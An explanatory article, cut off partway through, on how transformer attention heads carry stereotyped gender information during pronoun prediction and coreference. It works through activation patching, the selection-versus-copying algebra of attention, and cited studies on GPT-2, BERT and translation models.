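# Attention heads that carry gender information in pronoun resolution and coreference

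## Attention heads, occupational stereotypes and the test sentences

Attention heads are components of the transformer, the neural network design behind almost all large language models. A head moves information from one word of a text to another. To continue "The nurse said that" with "she", a model needs information about the nurse at the word "that", where it computes what comes next, and only attention heads can bring that information there.

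The word "nurse" can refer to a man or a woman, but GPT-2, a family of English-language models that OpenAI released in 2019, gives "she" about seven times the probability of "he" after this prompt. The model learned to associate nurses with women from its training text, and some of its attention heads pass on the resulting gender information.

Researchers have tried to find the heads that carry gender information and to work out where in their computation occupational stereotypes enter. A head sets how much to draw from each available word and determines what information from that word to pass on. A stereotype could enter at either step, and experiments differ in the step at which they can detect it.

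### From words to vectors

A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. GPT-2 splits "The nurse said that" into four tokens, which occupy four positions, each with its own vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. GPT-2 small, the version with 117 million parameters, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, for a total of 144. The largest GPT-2 has 48 layers with 25 heads each.

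Each layer adds to the vectors. If x is the vector at some position when it enters a layer, the vector that leaves the layer is

x + (output of the attention heads) + (output of the MLP layer).

Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the original token vector and the output of all previous layers. Whatever a head adds in a middle layer therefore stays available to every later layer, unless a later component cancels it.

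The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, a plain feed-forward network, works on one position at a time. It can transform the vector at "nurse" based on what that vector already contains, but it cannot move information from "nurse" to "that".

GPT-type models also apply a causal mask, so no position receives information from later ones. In the prompt "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", changing "she" to "he" leaves the vectors at "nurse" and "farmer" unchanged in every layer, because both nouns come before the pronoun. Any effect of this change on how the model treats the two people must arise at the pronoun or after it.

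After the final layer, the model converts the vector at the last position of the prompt, called the prediction position, into a score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are called logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities.

### Selection and copying

For each position i, a head multiplies the residual stream by three learned matrices to obtain a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The query at position i and the key at an earlier position j together set the weight that i gives to j:

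aᵢⱼ = softmax(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d), taken over all positions j up to and including i

outputᵢ = W_O (Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ)

Here d is the length of the head's query and key vectors, often 64 or 128, and W_O is the head's output matrix. The formula leaves out bias terms and layer normalisation, a rescaling step.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a head at "that" computes scaled scores of 2 for "nurse" and 0 for each of the other three tokens. Softmax takes the exponential of each score (7.39 for "nurse", 1 for each of the others) and divides it by their sum, 10.39. "Nurse" gets a weight of 0.71, and each other token gets a little under 0.10. The head then mixes the four value vectors in those proportions, multiplies the result by W_O, and adds the product to the residual stream at "that".

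An attention head computes its weights only from queries and keys, and only the values and output matrix determine what it moves. Elhage and colleagues call these halves the QK circuit and the OV circuit, and describe which tokens a head moves information from as "completely separable" from what it reads and writes. In plainer terms, the QK circuit handles selection and the OV circuit handles copying, although a head need not reproduce the word it attends to. In models slightly larger than their paper's toy transformers, Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that copy "some mixture of gender, plurality, and tense" from nearby words, which helps the model choose correct pronouns and verb forms. Both circuits read the same residual stream, however, so gender information stored at "nurse" can affect the key, the value or both.

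*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) gives a well-documented example of the two halves on a task unrelated to gender. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small predicts "Mary". Much of this prediction comes from a few "name mover" heads at the prediction position, which give the correct name an average attention weight of 0.59. To test copying separately, Wang and colleagues took the vector at a name's position, passed it through a name mover's value and output matrices as if the head had attended only to that position, and checked whether the same name was among the five highest-scoring tokens. It was in more than 95% of samples, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

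Which name the name movers select depends on other heads, which write into the name movers' queries and steer attention away from the repeated name, John. Wang and colleagues traced 26 heads in all. These heads form a circuit, a set of components and connections that reproduces a model's behaviour on one task.

### How a word acquires attributes

An attention head can pass on only the information at the position it attends to, or what its own matrices can compute from that information. The token vector for "nurse" may already carry a female association before the first layer, and later layers can add to it. An influential account of how they do so comes from research on how language models recall facts.

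Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which a model should continue with "Apple". They used the largest GPT-2 and GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on about 1,200 prompts each, all of which the model completed correctly. Their account has three steps:

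- Early MLP layers enrich the subject. By the middle and upper layers, the vector at the last token of "Beats Music" encodes many attributes of the company.
- Information about the relation ("is owned by") reaches the prediction position.
- Attention heads in the upper layers extract the one attribute that fits the relation and bring it to the prediction position.

To measure enrichment, Geva and colleagues converted the subject's vector into a ranking of vocabulary tokens and calculated the share of the top 50 that also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. In the largest GPT-2, this share fell by about 88% when they switched off the early MLP layers at the subject's position, and by less than 30% when they switched off attention there.

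Geva and colleagues tested for extraction by checking whether the top token in a layer's update to the prediction position matched the model's final answer. The combined output of a layer's attention heads matched in at least one layer for 68.2% of the prompts, while the output of an MLP layer matched for 31.3%. When extraction occurred, the correct attribute ranked around 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so the heads were not just relaying an answer that already ranked first. For 30.2% of these extractions in GPT-2, they found a head whose value and output matrices encoded the link between subject and attribute.

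If the account extends to occupations, early MLP layers would add female-associated information at "nurse", and heads in later layers would carry it to the position where the model chooses between "he" and "she". This is an extrapolation, because Geva and colleagues tested facts, not stereotypes. Their method of reading a vector as a list of words is also approximate, especially in early layers. In addition, some heads encode links in their own matrices, so an association might be stored partly at the noun and partly in the head that reads from it.

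### Two tasks and two kinds of gender

Pronoun resolution and pronoun prediction are different tasks, although papers on gender bias often treat them together. In pronoun resolution, the text contains a pronoun and the model must link it to one of the people mentioned. This is a case of coreference resolution, the general problem of working out which phrases refer to the same person or thing. An example is "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", which has two candidates and already includes a gendered pronoun at the position where the model predicts the next word. In pronoun prediction, the model must supply the pronoun, as in "The nurse said that", which has only one candidate.

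Words like "woman", "brother" and "actress" have lexical gender, which is part of the word's meaning (some papers call it "factual" or "definitional" gender). "Nurse" and "farmer" have only stereotypical gender, which a model associates with the word even though its meaning doesn't specify one. A head that carries "female" from "woman" to a later pronoun is doing grammar correctly, but if it does the same for "nurse", it is passing on a stereotype. An experiment needs both kinds of word to tell whether the model uses the same mechanism for them.

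### Winogender, WinoBias and Professions

Three sets of sentences supply much of the test material. *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) introduced one of them, the Winogender sentences. Each has one occupation, one other participant and a pronoun. In one pair, a paramedic gives a passenger CPR. One sentence ends "even though she knew it was too late", where "she" is the paramedic, and the other ends "even though she was already dead", where "she" is the passenger. Replacing "she" with "he" or "they" does not change who is meant. Sixty occupations, two templates for each, two ways of naming the participant ("the passenger" or "someone") and three pronouns make 720 sentences. Ten crowdworkers judged each sentence, and the majority agreed with the intended answer on 718 of them. A system whose answer changes with the pronoun is therefore reacting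 to a difference that human readers ignore.

Working independently and under the same main title, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, built WinoBias, which puts two occupations into each sentence. It has 3,160 sentences and 40 occupations, which Zhao and colleagues sorted by the share of women in US labour statistics: 90% for nurses, 22% for farmers. The sentences come in two types, which Kotek, Dockum and Sun (2023), in *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*, illustrate with these examples:

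- **Type 1:** "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients." Nothing in the grammar settles who "he" is. The reader has to know that physicians have clients and hire people when they are busy.
- **Type 2:** "The secretary called the physician and told him about a new patient." Grammar settles the matter, since "him" cannot refer back to the secretary who is doing the telling.

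A sentence is pro-stereotypical if the pronoun matches the stereotypical gender of the person it refers to, and anti-stereotypical if it does not. The physician sentence is pro-stereotypical with "he" and anti-stereotypical with "she". Zhao and colleagues count a system as biased if it resolves the pro-stereotypical sentences more accurately.

WinoBias and Winogender were made for dedicated coreference systems, which output links between phrases. A language model outputs only the next token, so in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) cut the sentences off after the pronoun and compared two continuations. After "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", the continuation "was caring" implies that "she" is the nurse, and "was screaming" implies the farmer. They kept only Type 1 sentences from WinoBias, and only those whose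 shared opening ends in a pronoun. That left 160 examples from its development half, 130 from its test half and 44 from Winogender. Labour statistics don't cover participants such as passengers, so for Winogender they assumed that the participant's stereotypical gender was the opposite of the occupation's. The Winogender figures are therefore weaker evidence about competition between two stereotypes.

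For pronoun prediction, Vig and colleagues built the Professions set by filling 17 templates with 169 professions, which gave 2,873 prompts such as "The nurse said that" and "The nurse was promoted because". Crowdworkers had rated each profession for stereotypical and definitional gender, which let Vig and colleagues exclude words like "actress" and "nun" from their totals.

The two older sets, WinoBias and Winogender, have known defects. According to its Hugging Face page, WinoBias has grammatical problems and incorrect or ambiguous labels. Kotek and colleagues wrote new sentences because they suspected that more recent models had been trained on the WinoBias sentences. *WinoPron* (2024), a revision of Winogender, criticises the original analysis for treating different grammatical cases of a pronoun as equivalent and for measuring bias only on "he" and "she".

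### The bias ratio

Vig and colleagues measure bias in a prompt u by dividing two probabilities:

y(u) = p(anti-stereotypical continuation) / p(stereotypical continuation)

A value below 1 means that the model leans towards the stereotype, and a value of 1 means no preference. Their worked example uses GPT-2:

| Prompt | p(he) | p(she) | Ratio he/she |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse said that | 3.1% | 22.4% | 0.14 |
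| The man said that | 31.5% | 2.4% | 13.1 |

Replacing "nurse" with "man" raises the ratio from 0.14 to 13.1. Vig and colleagues call the proportional change the total effect, which here is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. For a profession with a male stereotype, such as "doctor", they invert the ratio to p(she)/p(he) and replace the profession with "woman". For the WinoBias prompt about the nurse and the farmer, the ratio is p(was screaming)/p(was caring), and they change "she" to "he" in the prompt.

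The measure exaggerates at the extremes, so a few strongly stereotyped prompts can dominate an average. If the nurse prompt had started from 0.07, the total effect would have been twice as large, even with the model's response to "man" unchanged. Wang and colleagues instead report the logit difference, the score of one candidate token minus the score of the other, which equals the natural logarithm of the probability ratio. For "she" against "he", it is about 2.0 after "The nurse said that" and about −2.6 after "The man said that".

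### Activation patching and the indirect effect

The total effect shows that the change of word matters, but not which components are responsible. For that, researchers use activation patching. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, set out the procedure, which on the nurse prompt would look like this:

1. Run the model on "The man said that" and save its internal values.
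2. Run it on "The nurse said that", but overwrite one component, say the output of a single head, with the value saved from the other run.
3. Compare the probabilities of "he" and "she" with those of the untouched nurse run.

The resulting change is the component's indirect effect. The term comes from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that separates the routes by which a cause reaches its outcome. A drug may act on a disease directly and also cause headaches, for which patients take aspirin, which then acts on the disease too. Vig and colleagues treat a neuron or a head as the aspirin. In their notation the indirect effect of a component z is

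y(nurse prompt, with z as in the man prompt) / y(nurse prompt) − 1.

If patching one head moved the ratio from 0.14 to 0.28, its indirect effect would be 1, a small part of the total effect of 92.6. The direct effect is measured the other way around, by changing the text to "man" while z keeps its value from the nurse prompt.

Patching detects only what differs between the two prompts, as Heimersheim and Nanda stress. Replacing "nurse" with "man" changes the gender, but it also replaces a stereotype with lexical gender and removes the occupation. A head that responds to this swap may carry information about any of these differences. Replacing "nurse" with "farmer" would come closer to isolating the stereotype.

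Inserting "man" values into the nurse run tests whether a component is enough to shift the pronoun, while inserting "nurse" values into the man run tests whether it is needed to keep "he" on top. The two tests can disagree. If two heads each carry enough gender information to settle the pronoun, disabling either one changes little, so both look unimportant in the second test. Wang and colleagues found backup heads in GPT-2 small that take over copying names only after the regular name movers have been disabled.

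A more recent objection is that the indirect effect also contains interaction effects, which depend on the state of the model's other components, as Vaidvanathan and Arbour (2026) show in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*. When they examined the circuit that Wang and colleagues had described, the measure either missed components whose importance depended on other components or overstated their importance. Ranking heads by indirect effect is therefore useful for finding candidates, but it doesn't reliably show how much each one contributes.

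The part of a head that an experiment tests depends on what the experiment overwrites. Overwriting only the attention weights changes which tokens the head selects but leaves the values as they were in the original sentence. Overwriting the head's whole output changes both selection and copying, so the indirect effect combines the two in a single number.

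## How a stereotype could enter through selection or through copying

Simple algebra separates the contributions of selection and copying when an attention head favours "she" after "The nurse said that". It also shows that only one of the two can vary in some standard test sentences.

### A head's push toward one answer

A head's output at the prediction position is a vector, but for a choice between two words a single number is enough. The model computes the logit of "she" by taking the dot product of the final residual stream with a vector for "she", and does the same for "he". Subtracting one vector from the other gives a direction that separates the two words. The dot product of a head's output with this direction measures how far the head pushes toward "she". Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, use the same number to rank heads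 on a task about weighing evidence. Because a head's output is a weighted sum over words, the number is one too:

push = Σⱼ aⱼ cⱼ

Here aⱼ is the attention weight on word j, and cⱼ is the push toward "she" that the head would produce if it attended only to word j. A negative cⱼ is a push toward "he". Selection determines the a's, and copying determines the c's.

Attention weights are never negative and always sum to 1, so the push is a weighted average of the c's. If no word in the prompt has a negative c, the head cannot push toward "he", whatever the weights are.

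The push covers only what the head writes. Later layers can transform that output, and a final normalisation step rescales the whole residual stream before the model computes its logits, so Li and colleagues do not assume that the push equals the change they would see after intervening on the head. The algebra below is exact for the head's own output but only approximate for the model's answer.

### Splitting a change into three parts

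Suppose a researcher changes one word of the sentence. Each weight aⱼ becomes aⱼ + Δaⱼ, and each contribution cⱼ becomes cⱼ + Δcⱼ. Multiplying out the new push and subtracting the old one leaves three sums:

change in push = Σⱼ Δaⱼ cⱼ + Σⱼ aⱼ Δcⱼ + Σⱼ Δaⱼ Δcⱼ

- **Selection**, Σ Δaⱼ cⱼ, is the change from moving attention between words while each word contributes what it did in the original sentence.
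- **Copying**, Σ aⱼ Δcⱼ, is the change from new contributions at the original weights.
- **Interaction**, Σ Δaⱼ Δcⱼ, arises only at words where both the weight and the contribution change.

The gains and losses in attention cancel out, so the selection term can be nonzero only if attention moves between words with different values of c.

The formula needs each word of one sentence to have a counterpart in the other. In *ICL-R*, Qiu, Yan and colleagues (2026) compared models answering questions about images with and without eight worked examples before the question. The sequences therefore differed in length, and they had to add a fourth term for tokens present in only one sequence. Measured by size, selection made up 29.2% of the four terms, copying 25.7%, the extra tokens 25.1% and interaction 20.0%. On average, the interaction opposed the total change, partly cancelling the other terms.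 These figures don't carry over to gender, but they show that interaction can be too large to ignore.

Researchers differ in where they put the interaction between selection and copying. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, use a version with only two terms, which is also exact because they count the interaction as part of copying. For very small changes, the interaction is negligible because it is the product of two tiny numbers. *Shared relations, specific choices* (2026) uses this small-change approximation on a binding task, in which a model must keep track of which items belong together. Updating the selection part of an approximation reduced its error more than updating the copying part in GPT-2 and Qwen2.5, but updating the copying part reduced it more in Llama 3.2. The balance between the two routes can therefore differ between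 models. Replacing "nurse" with "man" is not a small change, so studies of gender have to account for the interaction.

### Pronoun prediction: from "nurse" to "man"

The numbers in this example are invented. In "The nurse said that", a head at "that" gives "nurse" a weight of 0.5, and "nurse" has c = +2. In "The man said that", the same head gives "man" a weight of 0.6, and "man" has c = −3. All other words have c = 0. The push is 0.5 × 2 = +1.0 in the nurse sentence and 0.6 × (−3) = −1.8 in the man sentence, so replacing "nurse" with "man" changes the push by −2.8.

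| Term | Calculation | Change in push |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | (0.6 − 0.5) × 2 | +0.2 |
| Copying | 0.5 × (−3 − 2) | −2.5 |
| Interaction | (0.6 − 0.5) × (−3 − 2) | −0.5 |
| Total | −1.8 − 1.0 | −2.8 |

The selection term has the opposite sign to the total. The head attends more strongly to "man" than to "nurse", so when a researcher moves only the attention weights from the man sentence into the nurse sentence, the head reads more from "nurse" and pushes harder toward "she". The head's complete output in the man sentence clearly favours "he", but someone who ran only this test would conclude that the head works against the change to "he".

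The sign of selection's contribution can depend on how the interaction is counted. For the same head, selection contributes +0.2 and copying −3.0 if the interaction counts as copying, but selection contributes −0.3 and copying −2.5 if it counts as selection. A paper that reports how much of an effect "goes through attention" should therefore state which convention it uses.

The total of −2.8 includes the effect of lexical gender, so it also doesn't measure the size of the stereotype alone. With c = 0 as the neutral point, 2 units of the drop from +2 to −3 come from removing the stereotypical gender of "nurse", and the other 3 come from adding the lexical gender of "man".

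In a prompt like this, with one person and otherwise neutral words, selection can strengthen or weaken a gendered push but cannot create or reverse one. A head that gave "nurse" a weight of 0.8 would push +1.6 toward "she" instead of +1.0. If "nurse" had c = 0, the push would be zero at any weight, so this head can favour "she" only if it writes something female-associated when it attends to "nurse".

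### Pronoun resolution: from "she" to "he"

With two people in the sentence, selection alone can reverse the answer. In "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", let positive values of c now favour "was caring" (the nurse) and negative values favour "was screaming" (the farmer). The numbers are again invented. The nurse has c = +1, the farmer has c = −1, and all other words have c = 0. With "she" at the end, the head gives the nurse a weight of 0.5 and the farmer 0.2. With "he", it gives the nurse 0.3 and the farmer 0.4.

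The push moves from 0.5 − 0.2 = +0.3 to 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1, a change of −0.4. The selection term is (−0.2) × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = −0.4. The copying and interaction terms are both zero because the c's did not change.

In a GPT-type model, the causal mask keeps the two nouns' residual streams the same in both runs, so their keys, values and c's are the same too. Only the attention weights can therefore change what the head takes from the nouns.

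The source of the shift can be narrowed down further. Softmax makes the ratio of two weights depend only on the difference between their scores:

a(nurse) / a(farmer) = exp[ q · (k(nurse) − k(farmer)) / √d ]

In the example, this ratio falls from 2.5 to 0.75. The two nouns' keys are the same in both runs, so the change in the pronoun's query must have caused the fall. The pronoun's own key also changes, but that can only raise or lower both nouns' weights by the same factor.

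The pronoun's own value is the exception, because it differs between "she" and "he" and a head can attend to the position it is working on. If the head gives the pronoun a weight of 0.2 in both runs, and the pronoun's contribution goes from +0.5 to −0.5, the push falls by a further 0.2. The head is then copying from the pronoun, not from an occupation. Vig and colleagues raise the related possibility that the representation of "he" might make "was caring" less likely whichever occupations came before. Such an effect could also bypass the heads, because the pronoun's vector stays in the residual stream.

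Both continuations begin with "was", so the model chooses between "caring" and "screaming" one position after the pronoun. What a head writes at the pronoun can therefore affect that choice only through later heads, and c stands for its eventual effect. The argument also applies to heads that read the nouns from the position of "was", because the nouns look the same from there too. However, the mask keeps constant only the vector a head would write after attending to a noun. Later layers process that vector alongside a different pronoun, so its effect on the answer may differ somewhat.

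This follows from the architecture rather than from an experiment, and it holds for any weights the model might have learned. It also limits what a pronoun-swap experiment can show. Such an experiment may find that the model's response depends on which noun a head attends to, but its design had already ruled out a change in what the head copies from the nouns. The c's may still contain a stereotype. "Nurse" might favour "caring" because the job is associated with the trait, and a head might copy this association equally after "she" and after "he". Comparing the two pronouns cancels it out, so a researcher has to change the occupations to detect it.

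The derivation may also help explain why, when Vig and colleagues swapped pronouns, the total effect was close to the sum of the direct and indirect effects, which surprised them. Nothing guarantees this in a non-linear model, but they proved that the sum is exact if patching a head changes the bias ratio by the same amount in the "she" and "he" sentences. Across all heads and WinoBias examples, a straight line fitted to the two amounts had a slope of 1.04 and an R² of 0.78. Since the nouns contribute no interaction term, swapping a head's weights should have the same effect on its own output in both sentences, except at the pronoun. The remaining scatter could come from the pronoun's value or from later layers.

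This does not hold for bidirectional models such as BERT, where every word can receive information from words on both sides. In the first layer, the keys and values at "nurse" still depend only on the word and its position. From the second layer on, they can contain information about the pronoun, so changing "she" to "he" can change what a head copies from "nurse". Vig and colleagues also tested BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa. In those models, an effect that remains after swapping attention weights may include copying from the nouns.

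### Why the two routes are not exclusive

A head computes its keys and values from the same residual stream, so a single female-associated attribute at "nurse" can both increase attention from "she" to "nurse" and be part of what the head copies. Finding one of these routes in a head is not evidence that the other is absent.

Zou and colleagues give an example of a single change that affects both selection and copying. Without changing the text, they added a vector for some concept to the residual stream at one of ten positions and asked the model which position they had altered. In three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, they examined heads that affect whether the model reports an alteration at all. Compared with concepts that the models located less accurately, those they located more accurately made the heads' queries respond 1.20 to 1.80 times as strongly to the main change in the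 keys. The heads' attention weights also lined up 1.13 to 3.85 times as closely with the main changes in the values.

Zou and colleagues also found that accuracy fell further when they removed the effect of changed values than when they removed the effect of changed attention weights. But their value term includes the interaction between the two changes, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from copying alone.

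The routes also connect across layers. Elhage and colleagues point out that whatever an earlier head writes can enter a later head's query, key or value. Take the prompt "The nurse thanked the farmer, and then". An early head could copy female-associated information from "nurse" to "then". With this information in its query, a later head at "then" might attend more to "nurse" than to "farmer". A test of the early head would show copying and a test of the later head would show selection, although both are part of the same flow of information. Wang and colleagues found this kind of arrangement for names, where some heads write into the queries of the name movers.

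The reverse can happen too. In the sentence about the injured farmer, a head might select the nurse and write information about the nurse at the pronoun. If a later head at "was" attends to the pronoun, it copies a value that already contains the result of that selection. The difference between "she" and "he" in the later head would look like copying from the pronoun, even though part of it came from the earlier choice between the nouns.

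One head can also copy information that another head has already copied. Elhage and colleagues call two heads linked in this way a single "virtual attention head", because together they still only move information. Dunefsky and Cohan (2024) traced such a chain in GPT-Neo-1.3B, an open model with 24 layers, on prompts that contain a typically male or female first name. The chain runs through one head each in layers 6, 9 and 13 and affects the choice between "she" and "he". Examining only the last head would not show where the gender information came from.

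### What each kind of experiment can detect

Different interventions on the same head can give different answers, as Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026) show in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*. They trained small transformers to follow arrows in a graph and chose pairs of inputs for which the interventions should produce different results. In the first input, the head attends to node C, whose arrow leads to D. In the second, it attends to node A, whose arrow leads to B, while the arrow from C leads to E. Transferring the attention weights from the first input to the second should make the head attend to C but retrieve E. Transferring the head's whole output instead should make the answer D.

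The models answered E in 77.8% of cases when the weights were swapped and D in 80.9% when the outputs were swapped. For Ouro-2.6B, a language model asked who holds a letter after a series of handovers, the figures were 71.1% and 93.8%, with sixteen heads patched at once. Neither task involves gender, and all of these models run the same layers several times. But their heads use the standard formula, and the experiment confirms that swapping weights combines one input's selection with the other input's content.

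Researchers can separate the parts of a head more finely by patching its query, keys or values individually. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) gives formulas for replacing one of these vectors and recomputing the head's output. Patching a value changes only c, while patching a query or key changes only a. Comparing the query and key patches shows whether attention moved because of the attending position or the attended word. Their effects need not add up to the full selection term, because the query and key are multiplied together and the result passes through softmax.

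Some studies analyse the model's learned weight matrices instead of patching. Dunefsky and Cohan multiplied a head's value and output matrices by the direction that separates "she" from "he", which gives a vector whose dot product with a word's residual stream is c, apart from normalisation. A longer vector allows larger values of c, so its length indicates which heads could matter. Of the four heads with the longest vectors in GPT-Neo-1.3B, three also had large effects when patched. The fourth had the longest vector for "she" against "he" but only a small effect, which Dunefsky and Cohan suggest may be due to its query–key circuit. A head that rarely attends to gendered words can contribute little even if it is well suited to copying gender.

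Dunefsky and Cohan acknowledge that their method leaves out queries and keys, but argue that the information a model uses to prefer one word over another is in the value and output matrices. That is reasonable for pronoun prediction with one person in the sentence, but it fails for the nurse and the farmer, where the c's stay fixed and the pronoun's gender changes the answer by redirecting attention. A researcher could in principle analyse the query and key matrices as well, but Elhage and colleagues caution that the entries of these matrices are not comparable between queries and that there is no clearly right way to normalise them.

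The table applies each method to the two invented examples. Both result columns assume the causal mask, and the pronoun column leaves out the pronoun's own value.

| Method | What it changes or measures | "Nurse" to "man" | "She" to "he" | Route it can detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the attention weights | a | +0.2 | −0.4 | Selection only |
| Replace the head's whole output | a and c together | −2.8 | −0.4 | Both, combined in one number |
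| Patch the query or the keys | a | +0.2 if patched together | −0.4 from the query, 0 from the nouns' keys | Selection, and whether the query or the keys caused it |
| Patch the values | c | −2.5 | 0 from the nouns | Copying only |
| Analyse the value and output matrices | c, without any attention weights | c = +2 and −3 | c = +1 and −1 in both sentences | Copying only, including copying that stays constant |

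## Where heads are seen to attend

The simplest way to look for heads that carry gender information is to run a model on a sentence and record its attention weights. This record, called an attention map, gives the a's in the push formula but not the c's, and it doesn't show whether a head changes the model's answer.

### Early maps of BERT and GPT-2

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, tested whether any of the 144 attention heads in BERT's base version follows coreference. For each word, they took the other word a head attends to most as that head's prediction. They scored these predictions on CoNLL-2012, a collection of documents with marked coreference links. Head 4 in layer 5 picked a correct earlier mention 65% of the time overall and 64% of the time for pronouns. Always choosing the nearest mention was correct 27% of the time, and a small rule-based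 system that checked gender agreement, among other things, was correct 69% of the time.

The head's accuracy is striking because BERT wasn't trained on coreference. But the scores don't show whether the head uses gender, since grammar, number and topic also help identify the right mention.

*A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (Vig, 2019) introduced a tool that draws attention weights as lines between words, and used it to look at gender in GPT-2 small. Vig gave the model the prompt "The doctor asked the nurse a question. She" and the same prompt ending in "He". The model continued the first as if "She" were the nurse, and the second as if "He" were the doctor. In one head, "She" attended strongly to "nurse", while "He" attended more to "doctor". Vig and colleagues later identified this head as layer 5, head 10 (5-10).

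As with the nurse and the farmer, the shift in attention between the nouns can only come from the pronoun's query, so this is a clear case of gender-dependent selection. It is weaker evidence of a stereotype, because "nurse" is also the nearer noun, and a head that attended further back for "He" than for "She" would produce the same pattern. Swapping the two nouns would distinguish between these explanations. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a review of research on BERT, warns that attention visualisations often rest on cherry-picked examples.

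In an earlier version of the paper, *Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models* (2019), Vig suggested finding the neurons that encode gender in this head and changing them to control the bias. Vig also planned to measure how attention affects predictions and to display the value vectors, which would make copying visible.

### From a translated noun to the pronoun

Studies of translation have mapped attention over many more sentences. Italian usually marks the gender of a profession, so a system translating "The analyst consulted with the librarian because she knows a lot about books" must choose between "la bibliotecaria" and "il bibliotecario". The pronoun's lexical gender shows which is correct, but the stereotype attached to the profession can override it. Attention also runs from the noun to the pronoun, the opposite direction from Vig's example.

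*Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) compared three models, each with 7 billion parameters and 1,024 heads. Llama 2 is a general-purpose model from Meta. TowerBase is Llama 2 trained further on multilingual text, including translations, and TowerInstruct is TowerBase trained to follow translation instructions. The sentences came from WinoMT, a translation test built from Winogender and WinoBias.

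For every head, they measured the attention that went to the pronoun while the model generated the Italian noun and its article. They used only pairs of sentences, identical except for "he" or "she", in which the model had translated both versions with the correct gender. They averaged over 195 such pairs and mapped only the feminine pronouns. Attention was strongest in layers 8 to 20, and two heads in layer 15 stood out:

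| Measure | Llama 2 | TowerBase | TowerInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 10: attention to "she" or "her" from the noun it refers to | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Head 25: the same | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Head 10: attention from the other person's noun | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Head 25: the same | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Pairs with both genders translated correctly | 13.1% | 12.3% | 36.7% |
| Masculine translations when the English pronoun is "they" | 85.3% | 85.6% | 75.2% |

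The low attention from the other person's noun shows that these heads attend to a pronoun mainly when it refers to the person whose profession the model is translating, rather than every time the model translates a profession. However, the maps include only successful translations, so they cannot show whether attention to the pronoun is lower when the model gets the gender wrong.

Attention and accuracy also rise at different stages. Most of the increase in attention comes between Llama 2 and TowerBase, where the share of correct pairs falls slightly. That share then triples in TowerInstruct, although attention in the two heads barely changes. Manna and colleagues suggest that the extra training on translation data helps the model pick up the pronoun, but that only instruction training lets it use this information in its output. If so, the gain in TowerInstruct might come from changes in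 what the two heads copy, in other heads, or in the MLP layers. Attention weights cannot distinguish between these possibilities, and the paper describes its attention evidence as correlational.

They left out masculine pronouns because these generally drew weaker attention in a preliminary inspection. They suggest that stronger attention to feminine pronouns probably compensates for their lower frequency in the training data. A model that defaults to masculine forms has to use "she" to override that default but does not need to rely much on "he". The high share of masculine translations for "they" fits this explanation. They did not, however, test it by varying how often each pronoun appeared in training.

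*Are We Paying Attention to Her?* (Manna, Alishahi and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, found a similar asymmetry in models with a different design. In these models, OPUS-MT, NLLB-200 and mBART, an encoder processes the whole English sentence in both directions before a decoder produces the translation. The researchers measured the encoder's attention from the English noun to the pronoun. The sentences averaged about 13 words, so evenly spread attention would give each word about 0.08, and they looked for heads that gave the pronoun well above that. OPUS-MT had one such head, in layer 2, while the other two models had at least two each, in deeper layers.

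Attention to feminine pronouns was concentrated in a few heads, while attention to masculine pronouns was weaker and more scattered, especially in OPUS-MT and mBART. In NLLB-200, by contrast, some heads responded more to feminine pronouns and others more to masculine ones.

This comparison mixes the pronoun's gender with its fit to the stereotype. Among the correctly translated pairs, the profession was stereotypically female in 82% for OPUS-MT, 69% for NLLB-200 and 62% for mBART, so "she" usually matched the stereotype and "he" usually contradicted it. A head that attends more to a pronoun when it fits the profession would produce the same asymmetry without treating feminine pronouns differently. The 2025 paper acknowledges the imbalance and proposes activation patching next. TowerInstruct's correct pairs are split almost evenly, 50.4% to 49.6%, so attention maps for both pronouns in that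 model would largely avoid the problem.

### Bias scores at queries, keys and values

In *Detecting Gender Bias in Transformer-based Models*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2021) measured gender bias at several points inside each layer of BERT: the queries, the keys, the values, the averaged attention (the values after weighting and summing) and the layer's final output. These measurements seem to address selection and copying directly. The researchers used 60,548 Wikipedia sentences, each with an occupation and pronouns of both genders.

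One of their examples is "She accompanied him on stage and on several recordings before becoming a nurse". The measure starts from the attention that "nurse" gives to the male pronouns, T_m, and to the female pronouns, T_f:

bias = (T_m − T_f) / √(T_m² + T_f²)

They then swap the genders, so that the sentence begins "He accompanied her", recalculate the bias and multiply the two results. If the product is positive, the same gender drew more attention in both versions, and they count the head as biased.

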